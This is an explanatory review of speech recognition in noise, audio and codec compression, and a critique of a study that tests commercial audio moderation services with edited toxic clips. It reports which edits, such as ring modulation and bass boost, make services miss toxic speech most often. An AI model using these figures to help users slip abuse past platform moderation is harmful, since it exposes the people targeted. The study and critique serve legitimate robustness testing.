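People are no longer much better than the best recognisers at understanding English speech in noise, although researchers generally assumed until about 2020 that people were much better than software at this task. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) had 20 people transcribe recordings with SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB, and ran recognisers on the same material. The table shows word accuracy (100% minus the WER).

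| Listener or recogniser | Clean speech (%) | Noisy speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 98.1 | 94.1 |
| Whisper base | 97.4 | 85.4 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 96.1 | 70.2 |

In noise, the listeners made almost three times as many errors as Parakeet, even though they could pause and replay the recordings. Some of these errors may be typing mistakes or memory lapses, since the recordings lasted 11 seconds on average and the listeners missed about 5% of words even in clean speech. But noise raised their error rate by almost ten percentage points and Parakeet's by only two.

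Given these results, if ordinary noise causes a strong English recogniser to lose many words, listeners have probably lost many too. Weaker recognisers still lose more words in noise than people do. Wav2Vec did slightly better than people on clean speech but far worse in noise, so a moderation service that uses an older or smaller model could miss insults that players understand.

The kind of noise also matters. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British listeners with several speech recognisers in steady noise and in pub noise. Only the large version of Whisper beat the listeners, and it did so in every condition except pub noise, where, according to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, it equalled them.

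People may still recognise speech better than automated systems in reverberant rooms. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, measured the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which people and Whisper recognised half the words. For German speech in reverberant rooms, Whisper needed an SNR at least 5.9 dB higher than people did, or nearly four times as much speech power relative to the noise. Much of this gap may come from the language, since Whisper's threshold was 4.9 dB worse for German than for US English even without reverberation. If the same difference held in reverberant rooms, people's advantage in English would be only about 1 dB.

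Whisper came close to ordinary listeners in another language too. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) tested Arabic sentences in the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. At −10 dB the WER was 40% for sighted students with normal hearing, 45% for Whisper and 15% for blind listeners. The difference between Whisper and the students was not statistically significant. The ranking of the groups is more reliable than the exact rates, which are doubtful because the study also reports Whisper's WER at −10 dB as 25% on commands and 20% on questions, and these cannot average 45%.

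People and software seem to have different strengths when voices compete. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports that listeners could nearly always repeat a chosen talker's sentence, while a recogniser often mixed both speakers' words or produced gibberish. The evidence is thin, since the study had nine volunteers and took some of its human results from earlier work. *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks* (2025) found that larger audio-language models were much better than people at taking in information from two or three voices at once. That could help moderation, where the abusive voice may be in the background.

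### How knowledge of language fills the gaps

A recogniser can identify a word that noise has partly hidden because some words are much more likely than others in a given sentence. Older recognisers multiplied two separate estimates:

P(word | sound) ∝ P(sound | word) · P(word)

The first factor on the right measures how well the sound fits the word. The second is the word's probability in that context, which comes from a language model. Current recognisers usually learn both together but work similarly. When noise makes several words fit the sound about equally well, the recogniser chooses the most probable one in that context.

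If a short burst of noise replaces a consonant in a recording, people often still hear the consonant. The effect is stronger in real words than in made-up ones, and it disappears if silence replaces the sound. Gessinger and colleagues tested wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper with pairs such as "taxonomy" and the invented "nastonomy", and checked whether the encoders' vectors still contained the features of the damaged consonant. Wav2vec 2.0 restored the features better than Whisper did, and more accurately in real words than in invented ones. It has no separate language model, so its encoder must have learned patterns of real words during training, which used unlabelled speech first and then speech with transcripts.

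Context helps most when some of the sound survives. Ginjala and colleagues also silenced 30% of each recording in scattered pieces, which raised Qwen's WER to 33.9% and Whisper large-v3's to 36.8%, several times their error rates at 0 dB. Context alone was seldom enough for the models to recover the silenced speech, whereas in noise they could combine it with traces of the speech.

A recogniser with too little sound may also write text that nobody said. With 30% of the audio silenced, the small version of Whisper inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops that repeated the same phrase, while Qwen inserted 1,353. *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024) reports that in babble from eight talkers, Whisper's accuracy began to fall quickly at about 5 dB. At −10 dB it averaged three character errors for every character spoken, so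 it must have added a great deal of text. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists related faults in recognisers built on large language models, including needless repetition and the loss of long stretches of speech.

Most wrong guesses are harder to notice than a loop. The University of Zurich reports that listeners in Patman and Chodroff's experiment tended to write fragments when they missed words, while Whisper usually wrote a complete, grammatical sentence but sometimes filled the gaps with completely wrong information. A moderator can at least see from a fragment that something is missing. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues found in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* that Whisper matched or beat human accuracy on non-native speech, but that its answers differed more from people's as the noise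 increased.

### When the decisive word is a rare slur

The same knowledge of language could make a recogniser more likely to miss a rare slur. Suppose a slur sounds like an ordinary word that is 50 times as probable in the sentence. In a clean recording, the sound fits the slur 1,000 times better than the ordinary word, so the recogniser rates the slur 20 times as likely overall. If noise reduces the 1,000 to 10, the recogniser rates the ordinary word five times as likely. A listener who knows the speaker or the background to the quarrel may still understand the slur.

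This is an inference, because none of these experiments measured how often noise causes a recogniser to lose a slur. There is good evidence that recognisers are more likely to get rare words wrong in general. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) sorted the words in audiobook recordings by how often they occur in a large body of text. Even without added noise, the recogniser replaced 58.8% of the rarest words with other words, compared with 1.35% of the most common ones. Novitasari, Fukuda and colleagues at IBM report in *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) that recognisers built on large language models have the same weakness. In the NatWest study, the name of a common British retailer came out correctly in only 56.3% of the 2,703 recordings that contained it, and was missing altogether in 24.4%.

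Recognisers are probably less likely to miss common swear words in noise than rare slurs, since swear words appear often in films, songs and online video. Context can also favour toxic words. After "you stupid", an insult is more probable than most other words, so a recogniser may restore one that noise has nearly hidden, or write one that the speaker never said. To test whether rare slurs are missed more often, researchers could add the same noise to pairs of sentences that differ in one word, a rare slur in one and a similar-sounding common word in the other, and count how often the recogniser misses each.

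## Volume compression and file compression

Lists of audio edits often say only "compression", which makes it easy to confuse two different edits. Volume compression reduces the gap between loud and quiet passages. File compression shrinks an audio file by discarding detail, as MP3 and Opus do. A recording can have either one without the other, and they affect speech recognition very differently.

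### Volume compression

A volume compressor tracks the level of the sound and turns down whatever exceeds a threshold T (a volume level, unrelated to the threshold of a moderation system). Above T, with all levels in decibels,

output = T + (input − T) / R

where R is the compression ratio. The levels are negative because digital audio counts down from the loudest value a file can store, which is 0 dB. Suppose T is −20 dB, R is 4 and a vowel reaches −8 dB. The vowel exceeds the threshold by 12 dB, the compressor keeps a quarter of that excess, and the vowel comes out at −17 dB. A consonant at −28 dB is below the threshold and does not change, so the gap between the two sounds shrinks from 20 dB to 11 dB. Many compressors then turn up the whole recording to restore its loudness, which makes the quiet consonants easier to hear.

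Most cues to the words survive because a simple compressor changes all frequencies by the same amount at any moment:

log |Y(t, f)|² = log |X(t, f)|² + g(t)

Here g(t) is the change in volume at time t. A compressor adds the same number to every point in a column of the spectrogram, whereas a filter does this for each row. The formants keep their frequencies and relative strengths. Speech and background noise at the same moment change by the same amount, but noise in the pauses becomes louder relative to the speech.

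Speech models are used to differences in volume, and some even compress the range of their input themselves. *Learnable Nonlinear Compression for Robust Speaker Verification* (2022) describes a method that transforms each energy value X in the spectrogram into

Y = (X + δ)^r − δ^r

where δ is a small positive number. For energies far above δ, setting r to 0.5 halves every difference in decibels, much like a volume compressor with a ratio of 2.

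A constant change in volume also barely affects speech recognition. *TeleASR-Amharic* (Marilign, Molero and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognisers on Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages. Turning the recordings down by 15 dB raised the word error rate (WER) of the best recogniser overall only from 40.57% to 40.59%.

Extreme settings can do more damage. If R is very large, almost nothing rises above T, and if the compressor also reacts instantly, it clips the audio. Volume compression could also hide some toxicity in the tone of voice by reducing the difference in loudness between shouting and calm speech, though a shout still differs in pitch and frequency balance. The "compression" in Wang and colleagues' moderation tests was volume compression, and it caused commercial services to miss between 0% and 9.3% of the clips.

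### How file compression discards detail

An uncompressed recording with 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample has a bitrate of 256 kbps. Opus, a codec (a program that encodes and decodes sound), can encode speech at 6 kbps, less than a fortieth of that. This shrinks a six-second voice message from 192,000 bytes to 4,500. The detail the codec discards cannot be recovered.

An MP3 or AAC encoder cuts the sound into short overlapping blocks and splits each block into frequency components. It estimates which components a listener could not hear because louder sounds mask them. It then rounds each component's value, using larger steps where masking should hide the error. With steps of 10, a value of 47 becomes 50 and a value of 3 becomes 0, so weak components vanish. If the bitrate is too low to keep the rounding errors inaudible, the encoder also removes high frequencies, and the remaining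 errors become audible.

The estimate of masking is based on human hearing. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) reports that the developers of LAME, an MP3 encoder, used listening tests to tune the encoder's model of hearing. Software might use details that people cannot hear, but the cues that distinguish words are mostly audible, so the encoder is designed to keep them. File compression at high bitrates should therefore do little harm to speech recognition.

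Consonants are the most vulnerable to file compression at low bitrates. The loss of high frequencies weakens "s" and "f", and rounding errors spread over a whole block of audio, so some of the burst of a "t" can leak into the silence before it.

For speech at low bitrates, Opus predicts each sample from earlier ones:

x̂(n) = a₁·x(n − 1) + … + a_k·x(n − k) + b·x(n − P)

The terms with a₁ to a_k use the most recent samples and capture the formants. The last term uses the sound from one vibration of the voice earlier, which is P samples back, or about 133 for a 120 Hz voice at 16 kHz. The codec stores the predictor's settings and a coarse version of the difference between the predicted and real sound. A steady vowel is easy to predict and needs few bits. The hiss of an "s" is almost random, so the codec has to use more bits or represent it less accurately.

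Ordinary telephone calls mostly use a much older and simpler codec. *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio* (2025) reports that two versions of G.711 account for more than 99% of the telephone traffic handled by Infobip, a communications company. G.711 stores 8,000 samples a second at 8 bits each, or 64 kbps. It rounds loud samples more coarsely than quiet ones, which in effect compresses the volume before storage and expands it afterwards. It does not discard masked sounds.

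### Repeated encoding and lost packets

A phone may compress a voice message, a messaging service may decode and recompress it, and another platform may compress it a third time when a user posts it in a video. *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness* (2026), a study of software that identifies which program generated synthetic speech, notes that recordings often reach forensic analysts after one or more rounds of compression.

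Each new codec divides the sound differently and rounds values that already contain errors. If n rounds of encoding add independent errors of equal power, the total error rises by

10 · log₁₀(n)

decibels compared with a single round, or 3 dB after two rounds and 6 dB after four. The rise can be smaller if the same encoder processes the file twice with the same settings, because many values already lie on its rounding steps. The 2026 study tested only one round, so it does not provide a measured rate of decline.

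Re-encoding a recording at a high bitrate cannot restore what an earlier codec removed. A 128 kbps file may contain speech from a 12 kbps call, so a tester cannot judge the damage from the final file's bitrate.

Live calls can also lose packets, the small pieces of data that carry the sound. A decoder usually fills a short gap with a fading copy of the preceding sound, but it cannot reconstruct a consonant it never received. In codecs that predict new sound from old, an error can persist briefly after the gap. At a reading speed of 4.65 syllables a second, a 200-millisecond gap removes nearly a whole syllable, which is enough to erase a short slur or the word "not".

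### Recognition after conventional file compression

Older tests found that MP3, AAC and Opus caused few recognition errors until the bitrate became very low. *Toward Domain-Invariant Speech Recognition via Large Scale Training* (Narayanan, Misra et al., 2018) tested a Google recogniser on spoken search requests. *NoLACE* (Büthe, Mustafa et al., 2023) compressed audiobooks with Opus and ran a different recogniser on them. The table shows results for recognisers not specially trained on compressed audio.

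| Test | Codec and bitrate | WER before compression (%) | WER after compression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search requests, 2018 | MP3, 64 kbps | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Search requests, 2018 | AAC, 64 kbps | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| Search requests, 2018 | Opus, 24 kbps | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| Search requests, 2018 | AAC, 23 kbps | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| Search requests, 2018 | MP3, 23 kbps | 10.5 | 13.6 |
| Audiobooks, 2023 | Opus, 20 kbps | 2.01 | 2.03 |
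| Audiobooks, 2023 | Opus, 12 kbps | 2.01 | 2.07 |
| Audiobooks, 2023 | Opus, 9 kbps | 2.01 | 2.15 |
| Audiobooks, 2023 | Opus, 6 kbps | 2.01 | 3.08 |

The choice of codec matters as much as the bitrate. At 23 kbps, MP3 added more than twice as many errors as AAC. Opus at 9 kbps added fewer errors than either did at 23 kbps, though this comparison across two studies is only rough. The error rate also rises suddenly as the bitrate falls. Lowering Opus from 20 to 9 kbps added 0.12 percentage points, and lowering it from 9 to 6 kbps added another 0.93.

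The tests used recognisers that are now outdated and clear audiobook speech, which can be degraded more than a shouted message in a noisy game before a recogniser misses words. Even so, the results make it unlikely that a normal music or voice bitrate hides many words by itself. Much of the accuracy lost at low bitrates came from the recognisers not being trained on compressed speech, since a version of the Google recogniser that was trained on it had a WER of only 10.6% on MP3 at 23 kbps.

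### Telephone speech in Amharic

Poor telephone connections cause far more speech recognition errors than moderate file compression. Marilign and colleagues listened to real customer-service calls from Ethio Telecom and identified common faults. They simulated these faults on new recordings because the original calls contained private information. Eight speakers read customer-service dialogues into smartphones in a studio, producing about 31 hours of speech. The table shows results for Ethio-ASR-Amharic, which had the lowest average error rate of the existing recognisers tested.

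| Condition | Main changes to the recording | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean studio speech | None | 40.57 |
| Room noise | Low, steady noise, sometimes with slow changes in volume | 42.74 |
| Wideband telephone | Only 200–3,500 Hz kept, mild volume compression, slight noise and hum | 49.29 |
| Varying telephone channel | Similar changes with randomly chosen strengths | 50.67 |
| Narrowband telephone with packet loss | Only 400–2,500 Hz kept, strong volume compression, distortion, heavy noise, hum and gaps | 79.36 |

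On the same studio speech, the recogniser's error rate nearly doubled, from 40.57% when the audio was clean to 79.36% in the narrowband condition. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, from 23% to 79%, but the 23% comes from a different set of recordings.

This rise came from several kinds of damage combined, not from file compression alone, and the simulation did not use an actual telephone codec. Keeping only 400 to 2,500 Hz removes the first formant of vowels such as "ee" and "oo" and most of the energy of "s". The distortion and heavy noise obscure what remains, and one to three gaps of 50 to 200 milliseconds remove some of it. The test shows how badly a poor connection can affect recognition, but not how much each fault contributes.

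A recogniser's accuracy on clean speech poorly predicted its accuracy over the telephone. OmniASR-LLM-7B, a large multilingual model, beat Ethio-ASR-Amharic on the clean studio recordings with a word error rate of 31.59%, but its error rate was 84.33% in the wideband condition. Another large multilingual model was the best recogniser in the narrowband condition, at 68.03%. All of these rates are much higher than those for English, where Tay and colleagues found that telephone codecs added only a few percentage points on average.

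Real telephone codecs also seem to blur word boundaries only slightly. In *Where Words Begin and End* (2026), a model trained on clean audio placed boundaries with an average error of 10.4 milliseconds on clean recordings and 16.5 to 17.8 milliseconds on recordings compressed with each of six telephone codecs. The added error is less than the 10 milliseconds between columns of a typical spectrogram.

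### Neural codecs on African speech

Neural codecs use one neural network to turn speech into a short sequence of codes and another to rebuild the sound. They can work at much lower bitrates than MP3, but they have to fill in more of the missing detail based on their training data. If that data contains few speakers with a certain accent, the rebuilt speech may differ from what the person said.

Okocha and Grant (2026), in *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, tested seven neural codecs on African speech. For speech recognition, they ran Whisper large-v3 on 49 recordings of conversations in African-accented English. Whisper's WER was 17.3% before compression. The table gives results for three of the codecs.

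| Codec | Bitrate (kbps) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAC | 24 | 29.2 |
| DAC | 16 | 28.3 |
| DAC | 8 | 29.7 |
| EnCodec | 24 | 29.4 |
| EnCodec | 6 | 32.5 |
| EnCodec | 3 | 37.3 |
| SemantiCodec | 1.40 | 35.9 |
| SemantiCodec | 0.63 | 47.1 |
| SemantiCodec | 0.31 | 76.2 |

The lowest bitrates were clearly the most damaging, but low bitrate does not explain DAC's results, which were almost the same at 8 and 24 kbps. The stated bitrates may also be inaccurate. *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio* could not reproduce DAC's stated 8 kbps and in some cases measured eight times that rate.

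The size of DAC's effect is uncertain too. Okocha and Grant give two figures in the same paper for Whisper's WER with DAC at 8 kbps, 29.7% and 21.2%, both for 49 conversations. The increase over uncompressed speech is therefore either about 12 points or about 4. With a different recogniser, Parakeet, WER rose by only about one point, from 11.4% to 12.5%. Part of the damage attributed to a codec can evidently come from the recogniser used in the test.

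Unfamiliar accents probably account for some of the loss. When the researchers trained a small part of DAC on about 35 hours of African-accented speech, Whisper's WER fell from 21.2% to 17.8%, close to its rate on uncompressed audio. They left Whisper unchanged, so the improvement must have come from the codec.

No listeners transcribed the compressed conversations, so the results show how neural codecs affect a recogniser, but not whether it missed speech that people could still understand. People may still have understood the speech at the higher bitrates, but at 0.31 kbps they might have missed many of the same words as Whisper.

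### Why better sound does not guarantee fewer errors

A decoder can make speech sound more natural while making it harder for software to recognise. Büthe and colleagues compared three ways of improving Opus at 6 kbps. Listeners rated resynthesis highest, in which a neural network regenerates the sound from the codec's data. But resynthesis raised the WER from 3.08% to 3.26%, while two methods that adjusted the decoded sound lowered it to 2.46% and 2.56%. The differences are small, but among the three methods, listeners gave higher ratings to those with higher WERs.

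The African speech tests contain a starker example. One version of the codec WavTokenizer ranked first on NISQA, a program that predicts how people would rate the quality of speech, yet Whisper got 68.5% of the words wrong. NISQA judges a clip without comparing it with the original, so a clear voice can score well even if the codec has changed the words. Measures that compare the two recordings predicted recognition errors better. Across the codec settings, the correlation with WER was −0.74 for ViSQOL and −0.72 for STOI, two such measures, but only −0.43 for NISQA. (The correlations are negative because higher quality goes with fewer errors.)

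Even measures that compare edited audio with the original can produce different rankings. *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness* found that MP3 at 8 kbps ranked in the middle of the tested codec conditions on a waveform measure but last on PESQ, which measures perceived quality.

### Toxic speech after file compression

No published test appears to measure how often moderation software misses toxic speech because of file compression. The speech recognition results allow only a rough estimate for moderation based on transcripts. If a single word determines whether a message is flagged, and recognition errors affect all words equally, the rise in errors from 10.5% to 13.6% with low-bitrate MP3 would cause the software to miss about 3% of the messages it previously flagged. The rise in the narrowband Amharic test would cause it to miss about 65%. Recognition errors probably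 don't affect slurs and ordinary words equally, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

How well a direct speech classifier handles file compression depends largely on its training data. If a platform trains the classifier on its own voice chat, the data probably includes the effects of the platform's usual codec. The same classifier may be less reliable on files from elsewhere or on chat after the platform changes codecs.

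File compression can make detectors of synthetic speech less accurate, which is an analogy for toxicity detection but not evidence about it. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) compressed real and synthetic recordings with MP3, AAC or Opus. On recordings collected online, one detector's equal error rate rose from 7.5% to 27.4% at 12 kbps, but only to 9.2% at 96 kbps. Neural codecs increased errors more, and the worst of the seven raised the rate to 46.6%, close to guessing.

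The effect also differs between detectors. Lysikova, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing*, tested nine detectors under eight codec conditions. They decoded every compressed clip and saved it in the same uncompressed format, so the file type could not affect the result. With AMR, a codec for mobile calls, one detector's equal error rate rose from 23.1% to 37.3%, while another's fell from 18.8% to 13.3%. The sample had fewer compressed clips than clean ones, which may explain part of either change.

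This analogy probably overstates the danger to moderation based on words. Detectors of synthetic speech often rely on traces that people cannot hear, and *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that compression impaired detection even when the sound quality remained high. Codecs are designed to discard inaudible traces but keep speech intelligible. The analogy fits better for a direct classifier that relies on subtle features of its training recordings, since compression could remove those features while leaving the insult clear.

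## Measured miss rates on moderation services

Transcription errors give only a rough idea of how often an edit makes moderation software miss toxic speech. Wang and colleagues measured this directly by sending edited toxic clips to five commercial services and an academic model and counting how many clips these systems stopped flagging. This appears to be the only broad test of its kind published by December 2026. Their paper dates from September 2025, and they were provisionally scheduled to present it that November at ASE, a software-engineering conference in Seoul.

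### Metamorphic testing

Testers normally check a program by comparing its output with the right answer. This is expensive for moderation, because people have to decide the right answer for every clip. Metamorphic testing instead checks whether two outputs of the same program are consistent. For example, the sine of 50° equals the sine of 130°. If a calculator gives different numbers for the two, a tester can tell that it has a fault without knowing the correct value.

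For moderation, the rule is that an edit which leaves a clip toxic should also leave it flagged. If x is a clip and T is an edit, the software has made an error when

flagged(x) = yes, but flagged(T(x)) = no

The method saves people from labelling every edited clip, but it works only if the edit preserves the toxicity. If an edit makes an insult unintelligible, a moderation service that passes the clip hasn't made an error.

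Wang and colleagues defined 14 such rules, 12 of which involve processing a recording. The other two change the wording or delivery, by using similar-sounding words or adding pauses and repetitions, so they are not edits in the sense used here.

### The pilot study of 2,000 clips

To base the rules on what people really do, the team collected 2,000 clips from YouTube, TikTok and two Chinese services, the video site Bilibili and the messaging app WeChat. Twenty annotators judged whether each clip was toxic, whether someone had altered it to get past moderation, and how. 1,603 clips passed this check. About 54% of those were in English and the rest in Chinese, and each platform supplied roughly a quarter.

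The pilot suggests that people use such edits, but it does not show how often. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they found the clips or how many contained each edit. They were looking for altered recordings, so the 80% that passed the check does not estimate how common they are on any platform. The annotators also had to infer the uploader's purpose from the sound alone. One passage in the paper describes part of the collection as everyday text messages read by a synthetic voice, and it is unclear whether anyone posted those recordings.

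### Seed clips and the error finding rate

The researchers made every clip in the main test with text-to-speech software, which read aloud English social media comments and sexual chats, and Chinese insults, erotic fiction and spam messages. They prepared 100 clips for each task. They sent the English clips to Gladia and AssemblyAI, and the Chinese clips to Baidu, Tencent and NextData. Tencent had no insult detection, which left 12 combinations of service and task.

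The researchers first submitted the unedited clips. The ones a service flagged became its seed clips.

| Task | Commercial services tested | Clips flagged before editing, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| English abuse | 2 | 79–88 |
| English sexual content | 2 | 60–99 |
| Chinese insults | 2 | 86–96 |
| Chinese sexual content | 3 | 53–97 |
| Chinese spam | 3 | 33–50 |

The academic model flagged 94 of the abusive English clips and 71 of the sexual ones.

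The measure of failure is the error finding rate (EFR):

EFR = (edited clips the software misclassifies / all edited clips) × 100%

Because the test starts from seed clips, the EFR is lower than the share of all toxic clips that get through. If a service flags a share s of the unedited clips, and an edit never makes it flag a clip it had previously missed, then

total miss rate = (1 − s) + s × EFR

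If a service flags half of the spam clips before an edit and has an EFR of 20% after it, the service misses 60% of the edited spam. Five sixths of those misses are clips it had already missed before the edit.

### Miss rates by edit

The table gives the range and median of results across the 12 commercial tests, with the median calculated from the published rates. The academic model has separate columns because it probably works differently. Wang and colleagues do not name this model in their results, but the one they later retrain classifies speech directly, whereas they believe most of the commercial services transcribe it first.

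| Edit | Commercial services, range (%) | Commercial services, median (%) | Academic model, abuse (%) | Academic model, sexual content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed change | 1.1–50.0 | 17.3 | 54.3 | 97.2 |
| Pitch shift | 1.1–61.5 | 3.9 | 40.4 | 75.4 |
| Bass boost | 3.3–96.7 | 37.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| Tremolo | 8.0–87.9 | 19.8 | 29.8 | 66.2 |
| Ring modulation | 44.2–100.0 | 80.3 | 58.5 | 98.6 |
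| Distortion | 0–100.0 | 15.1 | 26.6 | 46.5 |
| Added noise | 0–38.0 | 6.7 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Echo | 3.4–69.2 | 24.7 | 7.4 | 39.4 |
| Reverberation | 3.3–91.7 | 21.8 | 12.8 | 45.1 |
| Volume compression | 0–9.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Panning between left and right | 0–50.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The miss rate for each edit varied between tests. Reverberation caused one service to miss 3.3% of the clips in one task and another to miss 91.7%. An edit's highest miss rate can also be much higher than its typical rate. Pitch shifting caused services to miss up to 61.5% of clips, but the rate was 3.3% or less in half of the 12 tests. For added noise, the rate was below 8% in eight of the 12 tests, which fits the finding that modern speech recognisers handle noise fairly well.

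Volume compression caused few misses, as one would expect of an edit that leaves the formants in place, and it caused none in half of the tests. Ring modulation caused the most misses and was the only edit with a high miss rate in every commercial test. People may also have had trouble understanding these clips, since ring modulation distorts the vowels.

The results for bass boost are harder to explain, because the boosted frequencies lie below the formants that distinguish vowels. A very strong boost can damage the rest of the speech indirectly, but Wang and colleagues do not report checking for this.

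Nine of the 12 miss rates for distortion were 23.1% or lower. The other three, all from one service, were between 97.9% and 100%. This gap suggests that the service had a specific problem with the altered files, because if distortion had only made words harder to recognise, some rates would probably have fallen in between. The service's developers might be able to fix the problem without a better recogniser.

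The academic model missed more of the sexual clips than the abusive ones after every edit except panning, which caused no misses in either task. It had also flagged fewer of the sexual clips before editing, so its scores for sexual content were probably already closer to the threshold.

The team attributes the commercial services' generally lower miss rates to rules that protect them against altered input, and cites one company's patent for detecting sensitive text. A strong speech recogniser could also explain the difference. For abuse, however, the academic model's miss rates for ring modulation, echo and reverberation were below the commercial medians.

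The two changes to wording or delivery also caused misses. Using similar-sounding words produced miss rates of 13.2% to 90.9% on the commercial services, and adding pauses and repetitions produced miss rates of 0% to 46.2% in the eight Chinese tests. These results show that text filters can fail without audio processing, but they don't help to explain why a service stops flagging a recording after it is edited.

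### Ordinary edits compared with calculated noise

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with four ways of calculating noise against a particular model. Two of these require full access to the model's internals and caused miss rates of 79.1% to 90.5% on academic models for English and Chinese. The other two use only the model's outputs and caused miss rates of 10.5% to 35.0%. Their own method, which includes the ordinary edits, caused average miss rates of 57.2% in English and 41.4% in Chinese.

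The comparison favours the ordinary edits. The researchers kept the calculated noise faint but set no comparable limit on how noticeable the ordinary edits could be. They also generally allowed only ten rounds for calculating the noise, which is very few for methods that have to learn about a model from its outputs. The results for ordinary edits still matter for moderation, because keeping a model secret does not protect a platform from such edits.

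### What the human ratings measured

A missed clip counts as an error only if it was still toxic after editing. To check this, three trained annotators who knew both English and Chinese rated a random sample of 2,000 pairs of original and edited clips. They heard each clip separately from its counterpart, in shuffled order. On a scale from 1 to 5, the edited clips averaged 4.91 for toxicity, 4.29 for recognisability and 4.07 for realism, meaning how closely the edit resembled what real users do to avoid moderation.

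These ratings are good evidence that toxic content usually survived the edits. Each rating below 5 lowers the total by at least one point, so an average of 4.91 means at most 9% of the toxicity ratings were below 5.

The average recognisability score of 4.29 out of 5 is less reassuring, because Wang and colleagues do not give separate scores for each edit. That average is possible even if almost 18% of the ratings were 1s and the rest were 5s, though the actual ratings were probably less extreme. If one harsh edit made up 5% of the sample and every such clip received a 1 instead of a 5, the overall average would fall by only 0.2. The high average therefore cannot show that speech remained clear after ring modulation, the edit for which this matters most.

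It is also unclear what the recognisability score measures, because the paper describes two questions, about toxicity and realism, but reports three scores. The annotators did not write down the words they heard, so their ratings do not test intelligibility the way the listening experiments on sped-up speech do.

Annotators' expectations may also have raised the toxicity ratings. The sample apparently contained only toxic clips and edited versions of them, so an annotator who could not make out a sentence might still have assumed it was toxic. Including harmless clips with the same edits would have shown how often this happened.

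The annotators agreed closely, with a Randolph's kappa of 0.83. This measure corrects for the agreement expected if people chose among k possible answers at random:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where P is the share of judgments on which two annotators agree. With five possible answers, a kappa of 0.83 means that they agreed about 86% of the time. Agreement this high is easier to reach when nearly every clip deserves the top rating.

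The scores don't show that the edits went unnoticed. Nobody asked the annotators whether a clip sounded altered, and they generally had to hear an edit to judge whether it resembled real evasion. A human moderator might well find many of these clips suspicious.

### Small samples and missing clips

Some of the published rates do not fit the published numbers of seed clips. One commercial test reportedly had 33 seed clips, but its rates include 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.2%, which are 1, 3 and 6 out of 13. No whole number of clips out of 33 gives 7.7%. The same service's other test reportedly had 53 seed clips, but its rates fit 33. In both cases, 20 clips seem to be missing. At another service, two tests reportedly had 97 and 48 seed clips, but the rates in both fit 30.

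Wang and colleagues add to the confusion by reporting that they generated 22,071 edited clips, exactly 21 for each of the 1,051 listed seed clips. Either they did not use all of these clips in the tests, or the published counts are wrong. They say they have released their code and data, so other researchers may be able to check which is true.

A rate based on 13 clips is very uncertain. A standard way to calculate its margin of error is the Wilson interval:

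(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of clips and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 1 miss in 13, the observed rate is 7.7% but the interval runs from about 1% to 33%. For 8 misses in 13, or 61.5%, it runs from about 36% to 82%. Even 13 misses in 13 are compatible with a true rate of 77%.

The maximum rates for speed change, pitch shift, echo and ring modulation all come from this 13-clip test. Without it, the maximum for pitch shift falls from 61.5% to 43.9%. The others hardly change, falling from 50.0% to 49.0% for speed change, from 69.2% to 68.0% for echo, and from 100% to 97.0% for ring modulation. The small sample makes individual rates unreliable, but the finding that some services miss many edited clips does not depend on it.

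### Inconsistent averages

The abstract says the method achieved rates of "up to" 16.7%, 18.3%, 35.1%, 38.6% and 51.1% on the five commercial services. The results section gives the same numbers as averages over the edits. They can't be maximum values, because every service had a much higher rate for at least one edit.

The stated averages don't quite match the averages of the detailed results either. Averaging every published rate for each service, including those for changes of wording and delivery, gives 15.4%, 16.0%, 34.9%, 34.8% and 46.1%, each 0.2 to 5.0 percentage points below the stated average. The team may have weighted the tests differently, but the paper does not describe any weighting.

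The headline figure for the academic model is 45.7% in the abstract, 49.3% in the results and, for English, 57.2% in the comparison with calculated noise. Its published rates average 41.7%. For commercial products, the text gives three maximum rates, the highest being 84.8%, but the detailed results include rates of 100%. The detailed rates are therefore a better guide than the headline figures, and small differences between services mean little.

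### Missing controls

Changing the overall volume is one of the 14 rules, but it has no row in the results. It would have been a useful control because a moderate change in volume barely affects speech recognition. A service that missed many such clips would probably have a fault elsewhere, perhaps in how it reads files or detects speech.

The researchers also do not report resubmitting the unedited seed clips. Some services might give different verdicts on the same file, especially for clips close to the threshold. If so, a few of the misses would have occurred without any edit. However, random variation cannot explain most of the large effects, since volume compression or panning caused no misses in many tests.

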